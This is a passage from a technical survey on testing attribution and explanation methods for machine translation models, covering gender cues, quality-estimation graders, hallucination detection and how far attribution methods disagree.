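Translation models do rely on the wrong cues. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how much a model relies on gender cues when it chooses a gender. They found that models mostly ignored the cues and followed the stereotype. When the two conflicted, the models used male cues more consistently than female ones. If a model ignores *her* and translates *the doctor* as masculine, a faithful map should give *her* a low score, but a comparison with human marks would penalize the map for that low score.

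*A Tale of Pronouns* (2023) used integrated gradients to score how much each source word contributed to the translation of a profession, with the word *The* as a control. According to Hackenbuchner and colleagues, the pronouns did not stand out when the model got the gender wrong. One would expect this if the scores were faithful and the model had overlooked the pronoun.

The problem persists in newer systems. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that decoder-only models, the design behind most general-purpose language models, generally did no better on gender measures than encoder-decoder models. Further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, improved their use of context and made them default to the masculine less.

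Explanations can also fail. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) compared two ways of scoring why a speech translation model chose one gender over the other, one based on the difference between the two outputs and one on a relative score. On English-French data, the difference maps had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, so they revealed little about the choice of gender. The correlation for the relative score was 0.33. When the 2% of the input that the difference maps scored highest was deleted, the model produced fewer than 20% of the gendered terms in either gender. With the relative score, it produced more than 30% even after 20% of the input was deleted. The difference maps had picked out parts of the input that the model needed to produce the words at all. Both sets of maps came from the same model, so its use of cues can't explain why they differ.

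Sometimes the explanation and the model are both sound, but people marked too few of the relevant words. PECoRe flagged *votre* and *toi* in some SCAT examples because their level of formality has to match the earlier dialogue. These counted as errors because the translators had marked only cues for the gender of pronouns. Sarti and colleagues also discuss the English sentence *A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition*. Grammatically, *report* determines *has*, but *A* also shows that the subject is singular, and a model could reasonably use it. In speech translation, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that models often use the word *I* to link a gendered word to the speaker, whose voice contains cues to gender. Someone who reads the transcript has no reason to mark *I* as a gender cue.

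To find out which explanation applies, researchers can change the words and translate again. In the infirmary example, they could replace *rapport* and *report* with a word whose French translation is feminine, and separately replace *her* and *la* with *him* and *le*. The possible results are:

| Changing the marked words changes the pronoun | Changing the top-scored words changes the pronoun | Most likely reason for the mismatch |
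|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model used the wrong cue, and the map shows it |
| Yes | No | The map is wrong about this choice |
| Yes | Yes | Both cues mattered, and the map or the marks are incomplete |
| No | No | The model followed a default, or other words were enough |

In this example, the model already wrote *elle*, so changing *rapport* to a feminine noun should not change the pronoun. It would be better to measure the probability of *elle*, or to start from a similar dialogue that the model translates with the correct pronoun. As in any perturbation test, a replacement word can also introduce a new cue.

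Translating without the context, as in PECoRe, helps with the last row. If *elle* remains just as probable when the model sees only *it's in the infirmary already*, neither *rapport* nor *her* explains it. Comparing several attribution methods on the same model also helps. If only one points to *her*, that method needs checking first, although the others could agree and still be wrong.

### Training a model towards the marks

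Yin and colleagues also used the highlights to train models. Their training objective included a penalty that grew as the model's attention from the pronoun moved away from the highlighted words. They applied the penalty to one model from the start and to another only after it had learned to translate. The table compares both with the ordinary model.

| | Ordinary model | Penalty from the start | Penalty afterwards |
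|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on marked words, encoder | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Attention on marked words, cross-attention | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Attention on marked words, decoder | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy with full context | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy with marked words masked | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy with random words masked | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

The training made the models depend more on the words that people use. Hiding the marked words lowered the ordinary model's score by 7.4 percentage points and the other two models' scores by 15.0 and 31.7, while the effect of hiding random words stayed about the same. A model could satisfy the penalty with attention that looks right but has no influence on the output, and the masking results show that the training did more than produce such attention.

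Whether the training made attention a more accurate explanation depends on the type of attention. Cross-attention and decoder self-attention rank the three models in the same order as the masking test. Encoder self-attention ranks them differently: the ordinary model put the most attention on the marked words but relied on them least in the masking test. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which attention the later penalty applied to, so it is unclear which increases the training directly rewarded.

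The greater dependence also had a drawback. With the marked words hidden, the model that received the penalty afterwards was right only 55.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance and well below the 68.7% it achieved with no context. Yin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant context may have misled it. Its BLEU score was 32.3, compared with 33.5 for the ordinary model, although its F-measure for ambiguous pronouns rose from 0.36 to 0.48. The model with the penalty from the start improved on the ordinary model in both measures, with a BLEU score of 33.9 and an F-measure of 0.42. Neither model became significantly better at choosing between word meanings, for which the highlights in the training data gave no guidance.

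Training a model to match human marks therefore seems a reasonable way to correct it when it uses the wrong cues. But this can't improve an explanation of the original model, and it makes the comparison with human marks less informative, because the training has rewarded the match.

A fairer test would apply attribution methods not used in the training, such as integrated gradients or prediction difference, to both the ordinary and the retrained models. If hiding *rapport* changes the pronoun only in the retrained model, a faithful method should give *rapport* a much higher score in that model.

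## Finding translation errors with attributions and internal signals

People often disagree about which words decided a translation, but they can more easily identify which words are wrong. Researchers can therefore also use translation errors to test explanations. If a score reflects what a model did, it should differ where the translation is wrong.

The test can apply to the translation model, which produced the wrong word, or to a quality-estimation model (a grader). A grader uses the source sentence and the finished translation to predict how highly people would rate the translation. An attribution method applied to a grader explains the grade by scoring every word in both texts. If a grader gives *but I also believe* a low grade, the explanation can show which of the four words lowered it, but not why the translation model produced them.

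### A competition to explain grades

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, describe a competition in which six teams built systems to grade translations and explain the grades. The organizers had up to four people rate each translation from 0 to 100. The annotators also highlighted the wrong words in every imperfect translation and the source words behind them. The test set had 4,590 sentences in four language pairs, and 3,355 of the sentences contained errors. Agreement on which words were wrong ranged from a kappa of 0.45 for Estonian-English to 0.67 for Romanian-English.

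One Romanian sentence says that Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians on 20 August. The machine translation was *Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal*. All three annotators marked *withdrawal* as an error, two marked *Austria* and *in*, and one marked *20* and *August*. The organizers used the majority judgment for each word, so three of the ten words counted as errors.

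Suppose that an explanation ranks *withdrawal* first, *Austria* second, *August* third and *in* fourth. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Of the 21 pairs, only one is in the wrong order, because the wrong word *in* ranks below the correct word *August*, so the AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. Random scores give about 0.5. Average precision (AP) is the average, over all wrong words, of the share of words ranked that high or higher that are wrong. Here these shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the AP is 0.92. With random scores, AP is close to the share of wrong words in the data, so it is hard to compare between data sets.

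These are the AUCs for words in the translation, for the five teams that used no human word labels and for two of the baselines:

| System | Source of the word scores | Estonian-English | Romanian-English | Russian-German | German-Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | Attention trained on artificial error labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel | Attention scaled by vector length | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
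| Gringham | Match between source and target words | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| CLIP-UMD | LIME averaged with a second model | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| HeyTUDa | Several gradient-based methods combined | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Baseline | LIME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Baseline | Random | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The organizers present error marks as a test of plausibility, and the top systems show why the test should count only as that. NICT-Kyoto translated public texts automatically, compared the output with human translations to label words as right or wrong, and trained its grader on these labels as well as on sentence scores, so the grader's attention learned to mark errors. For German-Chinese, its grades correlated at only 0.29 with the human ratings, but its word scores were by far the best. Most translations in that set were good, which makes a high correlation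 harder to reach. Even so, if the grades often differ from people's, a faithful explanation of them should often mark different words than people do.

CLIP-UMD averaged LIME's scores with those of a separate model that detects differences in meaning between two sentences. In Estonian-English and Romanian-English, its grades were as accurate as those of the LIME baseline, which used the same kind of grader, but its AUC was 0.12 and 0.10 higher, respectively. Adding the second model improved the match with human marks even though it played no part in the grades.

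IST-Unbabel tried attention, gradients and perturbation on graders trained without word labels, and attention did best. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector improved the results further. This makes sense given the earlier example of *gentlemen*, where a large weight fell on a vector that the network had shrunk almost to zero.

### Several methods on the same grader

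The competition compared whole systems, so the grader and the explanation method often changed together. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, kept the grader fixed. They fine-tuned the multilingual language model XLM-R to predict human ratings, then applied four attribution methods to it: LIME, attention, integrated gradients and the information bottleneck. The information bottleneck adds as much noise as it can to the network's hidden vectors without harming the prediction, and gives high scores to the positions where it can add the least.

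Their error labels came from professional translators' corrections of the machine translations. A program aligned the two versions and labelled every changed word as wrong. This is cheaper than asking people to mark errors but less precise. In the competition's sentence about the Serbian troops, this method labelled every word as wrong because the translator had reordered the sentence. Across the competition's Romanian-English texts, it labelled 22% of the translated words as wrong, while direct annotation labelled 13%.

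The table gives AUCs for translations rated below 70, which were sure to contain errors. The last two rows are for methods that do not explain the grader. One uses the translation model's log probability for each word, treating low values as likely errors, and the other is a model trained on word labels.

| | Romanian-English | Estonian-English | Nepali-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
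| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Translation model's log probability | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Model trained on word labels | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Integrated gradients and attention clearly found errors, though the grader was trained without word labels. In Romanian-English, the word that integrated gradients scored highest was an error in 84% of the sentences, compared with 36% for random scores. But the log probability did about as well as integrated gradients for all three language pairs, and it gives no information about the grader because it comes from a different model. An AUC of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a method has explained the grade.

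LIME's low scores are also weak evidence that its explanations are unfaithful. It was the only method that explained the input words. The others explained the hidden vectors in layer 10, because a word such as *Austria* is wrong only in its context, and an input embedding contains no context. By layer 10, the vector at *Austria* can hold the result of a comparison with the source sentence. LIME also works by deleting words, and deleting a wrong word rarely repairs a translation. Deleting *Austria* leaves *Serbian troops started pursuing on 20 August in withdrawal*, which is no better than the original. If the grade falls after this deletion, LIME will attribute a positive effect to the word.

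A small experiment by Fomicheva and colleagues comes closer to testing faithfulness. They damaged half of a set of human translations by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping random words, then trained a classifier to recognize the damaged ones, which it did with an F1 of 0.97. The damage was the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the classifier must have relied on it. With the information bottleneck, the damaged words received higher scores in the later layers, and the source words received very low ones. This is expected, because a reader can usually spot a random word in an English sentence without reading the Spanish source.

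With the real grader, the source words mattered too. The corrected translation of one Estonian example begins *Evald cannot believe that Pille*, but the machine translation had *You* and *Pilate* instead of the two names. Both wrong words had high scores, and so did *Evald* and *Pille* in the source.

The grader may also have relied on word frequency. The highest-scoring words tended to be rare in the translation model's training data when it predicted a low grade, and frequent when it predicted a high one. Rare words are harder to translate, so this could reflect real errors. But a grader that just treated rare words as errors would produce the same pattern, and its explanations would match many of the human marks.

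### Dividing the influence between source and prefix

Researchers have examined how much the source and the target prefix each contribute to every word a translation model produces. A model that has stopped using the source is likely to produce output unrelated to it. Comparing the two contributions this way requires scores that are shares of a total, which most attribution methods do not provide.

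Voita and colleagues computed their source shares with layer-wise relevance propagation. Starting from the raw score of the predicted word, each unit of the network divides its relevance among the units that fed into it. If z_ij is the amount that input i added to unit j, then, leaving out constant terms, the part of j's relevance R_j that goes to i is

R(i ← j) = R_j · max(0, z_ij) / Σ_k max(0, z_kj)

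Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. The first input receives 0.6, the second 0.2 and the third nothing. At each decoder layer, some relevance passes to the encoder through cross-attention. The source share is the total relevance that reaches the source words, and the rest belongs to the prefix.

The rule ignores inputs that counted against the word. Voita and colleagues also tried weighting positive and negative contributions equally, but judged that the patterns in the resulting maps were not reasonable. So they chose a method that is supposed to be faithful partly by judging plausibility.

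Their findings fit the idea that a low source share is a warning sign. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, relied more on the source. Models whose training had not prepared them for their own mistakes in the prefix tended to rely on the prefix too much.

ALTI+, which Javier Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the shares differently. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), it treats each vector a layer produces as a sum of vectors, one from each input token, and estimates how much each contributed. It then combines these contributions across layers. If 50% of a vector comes from one position in the layer below, and 40% of the vector at that position comes from *glaube*, this route adds 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, to the share of *glaube*.

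ALTI+ takes less computation than relevance propagation. But relevance propagation starts from the score of a particular word, while ALTI+ explains the network's vectors, so ALTI+ would presumably give the same shares for *but* and *I* at step 1 of the German example.

### Translations that ignore the source

A hallucination is a translation that is partly or wholly unrelated to its source. Dale and colleagues give the example of a system that translates a sentence about the marvellous view from a window as *The staff were very friendly and helpful*. They tested whether a low source share reveals hallucinations. At each target token, they added up the ALTI+ shares of all source tokens, then averaged these sums over the translation.

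The data came from Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues, who had a German-English Transformer translate 1.8 million sentences and used ten detection methods to pick out 3,415 suspicious translations. Professional annotators judged 323 of these to be hallucinations and another 1,044 to contain less serious errors. A hallucination counted as fully detached if the source supported none of its content. The hallucinations in this dataset occurred naturally, whereas earlier tests of source share used ones that researchers had provoked artificially.

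The table compares source share with the average log probability of the words in the translation, which had been the best detector on these data. It also includes LaBSE, a separate model that turns sentences in different languages into vectors and measures how similar they are. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

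| | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| Source share | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE similarity | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |

For fully detached hallucinations, about two in three warnings based on source share were right, compared with fewer than one in three for log probability. For hallucinations in general, source share had no advantage. Hallucinations make up 9.5% of the data set, so flagging every translation would give a precision of 9.5%, not far below 12.5%. Dale and colleagues think the averaging is partly responsible, because a few detached words hardly lower the average of a long translation. Precision would also be much lower on ordinary text, where hallucinations are far rarer than among suspicious translations.

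This is the best test of explanations in this group. The annotators judged detachment by comparing two texts, so their labels do not depend on the translation model's internals or on any attribution method. The source probably contributes little to a translation that has nothing to do with it, and ALTI+ does find a low source contribution in these cases.

The inference can fail because an unusual source word could trigger a sentence that the model had memorized. The output would then be unrelated to the source in meaning even though the source had caused it, so a faithful method should report a high source share. The test also reduces each attribution map to a single number, so it would not detect the error if a method divided the influence correctly between source and prefix but assigned the source's part to the wrong words.

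Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, also built a detector from token contributions. They altered source sentences to provoke hallucinations, then compared the token contributions with those in normal translations. A detector based on the differences also worked on natural hallucinations in English-Chinese and German-English, where it outperformed strong classifiers that used quality estimation or large pretrained models.

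### Signals without a map

The simplest model-internal signals come from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. Surprisal is the negative log probability of the word the model wrote. In the German example, it is 0.87 for *but*, which had a probability of 42.1%, and 0.16 for *also*, which had 85.2%. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. Although *but* is a good translation, both signals are high at step 1 because *however* and *I* would also have been good ways to begin.

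Monte Carlo dropout can help to separate this harmless kind of uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. It translates the same sentence several times with different random parts of the network switched off and measures how much each word's surprisal varies. Suppose one word has a surprisal of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three runs, and another has 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. Both average 1.0, but the variance is about 0.01 for the first and 0.56 for the second. The higher variance suggests that the model's uncertainty about the second word is more likely to come from a lack of knowledge.

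In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared ten such signals on translations from two encoder-decoder models, mBART-50 and NLLB, and from Aya23, a general-purpose language model released in 2024 with 35 billion parameters. They counted a word from mBART-50 or NLLB as wrong if a professional had changed it, and used errors marked by annotators for Aya23. They also tested xCOMET, a large model trained on human error marks, both in its usual form, which only labels words, and in a version that uses the probability of an error. The table gives average precision.

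| Signal | mBART-50 | NLLB | Aya23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Entropy of attention weights | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy of next-word probabilities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Variance of surprisal under dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 | not tested |
| xCOMET, labels | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| xCOMET, probabilities | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Of the signals that needed no training on errors, those based on output probabilities did best. The variance under dropout beat the usual form of xCOMET, a model with 10.7 billion parameters built for this task. How widely attention was spread was almost no help in finding errors. This result concerns only the spread, so it does not show whether attention to a particular source word explains anything.

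Sarti and colleagues also examined the model's provisional predictions in its intermediate layers. A wrong word might become the top prediction only in a late layer, and the layer at which the final word first ranked top gave some information about errors, with an average precision of 0.39 for mBART-50 and 0.20 for NLLB. Surprisal alone gave more information and took much less effort.

Results for Aya23 varied considerably between language pairs. For Czech-Ukrainian, the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities had an average precision of 0.20, four times the random value and slightly above the 0.19 of xCOMET with probabilities, a dedicated error detector. For English-Japanese, its average precision was 0.03, compared with 0.02 for random scores.

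### The same scores with another annotator

For NLLB, six professionals per language had each corrected the same translations, and they often disagreed about what needed correcting. One English sentence was a question about why people *jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps*. NLLB translated the idiom into Italian as having to make an extra jump. One editor replaced this with an Italian idiom about doing somersaults. Another rewrote most of the sentence to ask why iPhone users go to so much trouble. Words that the first editor accepted therefore counted as errors for the second.

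The next table shows how much this affects the results for English-Italian. Each column uses the same translations and scores but a different editor.

| Editor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, random | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Average precision, variance under dropout | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| F1, variance under dropout | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
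| F1, xCOMET labels | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The average precision of the same signal ranges from 0.12 to 0.31 across editors, mainly because some changed far more words than others. The better method also depends on the editor. xCOMET wins with editors 1, 3 and 4 and loses with editors 2, 5 and 6. One reason is that Sarti and colleagues chose the best cut-off for the variance separately for each editor, so it could adapt to people who edited a lot, while xCOMET's labels were fixed. A study with only one editor would have reported a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on the editor.

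Disagreement among editors also limits how well any method can do. When Sarti and colleagues used one editor's changes to predict another's, the average precision over both languages was 0.28, below the 0.33 of xCOMET with probabilities. They recommend using several annotators and counting how many of them changed each word. Every method they plotted correlated better with these counts as they added editors, and the variance under dropout improved faster than the other strong methods. The words whose predictions varied most under dropout tended to be those that several editors changed.

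### From finding an error to explaining it

In the Google Maps sentence, the variance under dropout was highest at the first piece of *salto* ("jump") and at *devono* ("must"). These are sensible places to look for a mistake, since the model had taken the idiom literally. But the variance for *salto* is a single number, so it does not show whether *jump*, *hoops* or the Italian prefix led the model to the word. To find out, one would need an attribution map and then a test of it, such as replacing *jump through extra hoops* with *take extra trouble* and checking whether the error disappears.

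The inference also fails in the other direction, because a faithful map can look the same for a right word and a wrong one. The German word *Bank* can mean a bench or a financial institution. A model that mistranslates a park bench as a *bank* has probably relied on *Bank*, just as it would have if it had written *bench*. The faithful map gives *Bank* the highest score in both cases, so it cannot help detect the error. Such cases seem to be common, since Dale and colleagues found that the source shares of ordinary translation errors were distributed much like those of correct translations.

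Detecting errors therefore gives only indirect evidence about an explanation, and the evidence is stronger when the type of error indicates its cause. A fully detached translation implies that the source probably had little influence, which an attribution method can be checked against, while a mistranslated idiom implies much less about its cause. LaBSE finds hallucinations at least as well as source share does without using the translation model's computation, so, as with fast-align and word alignments, doing well at the task doesn't show that a method explains the model.

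Error marks are more useful for testing a grader, because it is meant to react to errors. Even there, a better check would be to correct *Austria* to *the Austrians* and see whether this raises the grade more than changing a word the explanation ranked low. Unlike deletion, a correction leaves a natural sentence, so this check avoids the main objection to perturbation tests. Professional corrections exist for thousands of translations, though someone would have to split them into single changes.

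Some language models write out their reasoning before they translate, which gives researchers another kind of explanation to compare with translation errors. In the annotation protocol of *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), an automatic detector flags a suspicious reasoning step, and a bilingual annotator decides whether the step is really wrong and, if so, whether the mistake is reflected in the translation. A model might misread an idiom in its reasoning and still translate it correctly, in which case the written reasoning was a poor guide to what produced the translation. If the same mistake appears in both places, the step may have caused the error, or both may result from the same misunderstanding. An annotator cannot tell which by reading, but a researcher could test this by correcting the step and having the model continue from there.

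## How far methods and tests disagree

Comparing attribution maps from two different methods for the same translation doesn't require annotators, a second model or deleting words. The comparison shows how much a reader's conclusions depend on the choice of method, but not which method to trust.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when two explanations of a prediction disagree. Most (84%) relied mainly on the set of top-ranked inputs, so they counted a different set as a disagreement. Many also counted a different order (72%) or sign (76%). All but one said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so the researchers based their measures of disagreement on ranks and signs.

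### Two measures on one pair of columns

Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of words that two methods both place in their top k, divided by k. Their stricter rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both lists. Kendall's τ uses the whole ranking. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both methods put the same one first. If C pairs match and D do not, then

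τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose that two methods explain *believe* in the German example with these made-up scores:

| | ich | glaube | aber | auch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.40 |

The gradient norm ranks the words in the order *glaube*, *ich*, *auch*, *aber*. For gradient times input, the order depends on whether signs are kept. Krishna and colleagues rank by absolute value, which gives *auch*, *glaube*, *ich*, *aber*. Keeping the signs gives *glaube*, *ich*, *aber*, *auch*.

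| | Sign ignored | Sign kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The same two columns can therefore look very different by one measure and nearly identical by another. When the sign is ignored, they have the same top three words, but no word has the same position in both, so the rank agreement is 0 and the overlap is 1.

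Chance also raises the overlap, especially in short sentences. Two random rankings of four words share half of their top two on average, while rankings of 20 words share a tenth. The τ between random rankings averages 0 at any length.

### Overlap in translation models

Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between attention, value zeroing and the gradient norm on four language pairs. They kept only the highest-scoring target token for each source token. The table shows how often two methods chose the same target token, in per cent.

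| | French-English | Spanish-Italian | German-English | English-Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and value zeroing | 66.9 | 57.0 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| Attention and gradient norm | 22.4 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 |
| Value zeroing and gradient norm | 15.0 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 16.4 |

If a translation has 25 tokens, random choices would match 4% of the time. The gradient norm matches attention more often than that, but still differs from it on about three quarters of the source tokens. Attention and value zeroing agree much more often, which is unsurprising because both take their scores from the model's attention layers.

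Some of the gap may come from choosing a target token for each source token, rather than a source token for each target token. Each target token's column adds up to 1 in an attention map, but column totals can differ in a gradient map. If a small change to any source token strongly affects the probability of one target token, that target token has high scores throughout its column and can be chosen for many source tokens. Picking the highest-scoring source token in each column would avoid this problem and would be closer to the usual question of which source token explains a target token.

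Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared the maps with tables that link source and target words of the same part of speech or grammatical role. These are the percentages of the tables' links that the maps shared:

| | French-English | Spanish-Italian | German-English | English-Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech: attention | 26.6 | 41.2 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| Part of speech: gradient norm | 25.3 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 30.2 |
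| Part of speech: value zeroing | 14.6 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 24.9 |
| Grammatical role: attention | 11.3 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Grammatical role: gradient norm | 11.9 | 22.2 | 4.9 | 15.9 |
| Grammatical role: value zeroing | 6.0 | 15.6 | 4.3 | 10.7 |

Even a perfect map would score well below 100% here, because it keeps only one link per source token, while the tables can have several. The low German-English figures for grammatical role may come from mismatched labels, since spaCy marks a subject as *sb* in German and *nsubj* in English.

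For French-English and German-English, attention and the gradient norm match the part-of-speech table almost equally well, but they agree with each other on fewer than a quarter of the source tokens. Two methods can therefore score similarly against the same reference even when most of their links differ.

Attention and saliency agreed more closely in models that transcribe and translate speech. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) reports moderate to strong Pearson correlations between cross-attention and saliency maps of the input. Averaging the attention over layers raised the correlation in almost every configuration. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, so it can be high partly because both maps have low scores for the many stretches of audio unrelated to a given word. The result isn't directly comparable to the 22% to 25% above, but it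 suggests that how closely attention and saliency agree varies with the model, the input and the measure.

### Lower agreement on more complex models

The most detailed figures come from text classification. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) applied attention and five other explanation methods to two classifiers on five data sets, using 500 examples from each set. With pairs of closely related methods excluded, Kendall's τ averaged 0.27 among the five other methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention.

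Agreement among the five methods averaged 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small pretrained Transformer. The gap could be much larger for a single pair of methods. On sentences from film reviews, τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 with the LSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT.

Two methods can agree on the most important words and still have a low τ. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words. If two methods rank the same three words at the top in the same order, and rank the other 17 independently, they will order 54 pairs the same way and agree on about half of the remaining 136. The expected τ is 54/190, or 0.28, which is about the average that Neely and colleagues found. We can't tell from their figures whether this happened, but measuring top-k overlap would distinguish it from disagreement about the top words.

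Nonlinearity may explain the drop from the LSTM to DistilBERT. If a model's score is 2x₁ + x₂ and both words are present, then deleting one word at a time, multiplying the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all give the words scores of 2 and 1. These methods differ only when the model's response is not linear, as in the earlier three-word example. Ding and colleagues also attributed the poor gradients of their Transformer to strong nonlinearity.

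How much explanation methods disagree depends partly on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. Greater agreement after such training would make the choice of method matter less for the new model, but we still wouldn't know which method was right about the original one.

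### The tests side by side

The next table ranks five methods on different tests, with 1 as the best. An equals sign marks a tie, and a dash means the study did not test the method. The data are German-English unless the row names another pair.

| Test | Study | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER | Ding and colleagues | – | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
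| AER, with SmoothGrad | Ding and colleagues | – | 1= | 3 | – | 1= |
| AER | Li and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 |
| AER, Chinese-English | Li and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Fidelity score | Li and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 |
| Original model given only the selected words | Li and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Fall in BLEU after masking, Chinese-English | He and colleagues | – | – | 2 | 1 | – |
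| Fewest words from the wrong source sentence | Vafa and colleagues | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Student, map in the encoder | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Student, map in cross-attention | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | – | 2= | 4 | 1 | 2= |
| Error marks, Romanian-English grader | Fomicheva and colleagues | – | – | 1 | 2 | – |

The rows for Ding and colleagues and for Li and colleagues use Transformers, and the student rows use Marian-MT maps combined by multiplication. The row for Vafa and colleagues uses attention averaged over all layers. Value zeroing matched attention in the encoder row, but no other study in the table tested it.

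Prediction difference ranks first in all four rows where it appears, but those rows all come from one study. Gradient times input ranks last in seven of its nine rows, although in the encoder test it trailed the gradient norm by only 0.1 BLEU. The order of attention and the gradient norm varies much more, with the gradient norm ahead in six rows and attention in three.

Matching rows are weak evidence when the studies share so few methods. Three methods can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated tests would produce the same order by chance one time in six.

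### Why attention and the gradient norm change places

By the fidelity score, the gradient norm beats attention on all six data sets. With the 2026 students, attention beats the gradient norm for both teachers and all three language pairs when the maps enter the encoder by multiplication. The two studies differ in almost every setting that could matter:

| | Fidelity score (2020) | Student models (2026) |
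|---|---|---|
| Model explained | Two layers and four heads in the smaller experiments | Marian-MT, with six decoder layers and eight heads, or mBART, with twelve of each |
| Attention scores | Source and prefix | Source only, averaged over all layers and heads |
| Gradient norm | L1 | L2 |
| Word explained | The model's most probable word | The human translator's word |
| What the second model receives | The top source and prefix words | The whole source map, with each column rescaled |

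The choice of which translations to explain can't be the main reason, because the German-English student still did better with attention (75.4 BLEU) than with the gradient norm (66.6) when Nourbakhsh and colleagues explained the teacher's own translations. The published results aren't enough to separate the effects of the other differences.

The ranking of the methods can also change when the maps stay the same, as it did when the students added mBART's German-English maps instead of multiplying them.

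Li and colleagues provide a similar case without a student. They gave the same selected words either to a newly trained proxy or to the original model with everything else masked. Lower perplexity is better:

| | Attention | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| German-English, proxy | 17.0 | 15.1 |
| German-English, masked original | 1,862 | 2,828 |
| Chinese-English, proxy | 27.3 | 16.5 |
| Chinese-English, masked original | 336 | 435 |

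The proxy's ranking deserves more trust because the original model was not trained on incomplete contexts. But both networks received the same selected words, so the ranking reversed only because the networks differ. A claim that one method is "better" is incomplete unless it specifies what uses the scores.

### The conflict over gradient times input

Li and colleagues report an alignment error rate (AER) of 73.5% for gradient times input on German-English, while Ding and colleagues report 36.4%. The method looks nearly useless by the first figure and fairly good by the second.

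| | Li and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Gradient times embedding, summed with signs | The same |
| Human links | German-English test set used by Thomas Zenkel and colleagues | The same |
| Training data | 4.5 million sentence pairs | 1.9 million sentence pairs |
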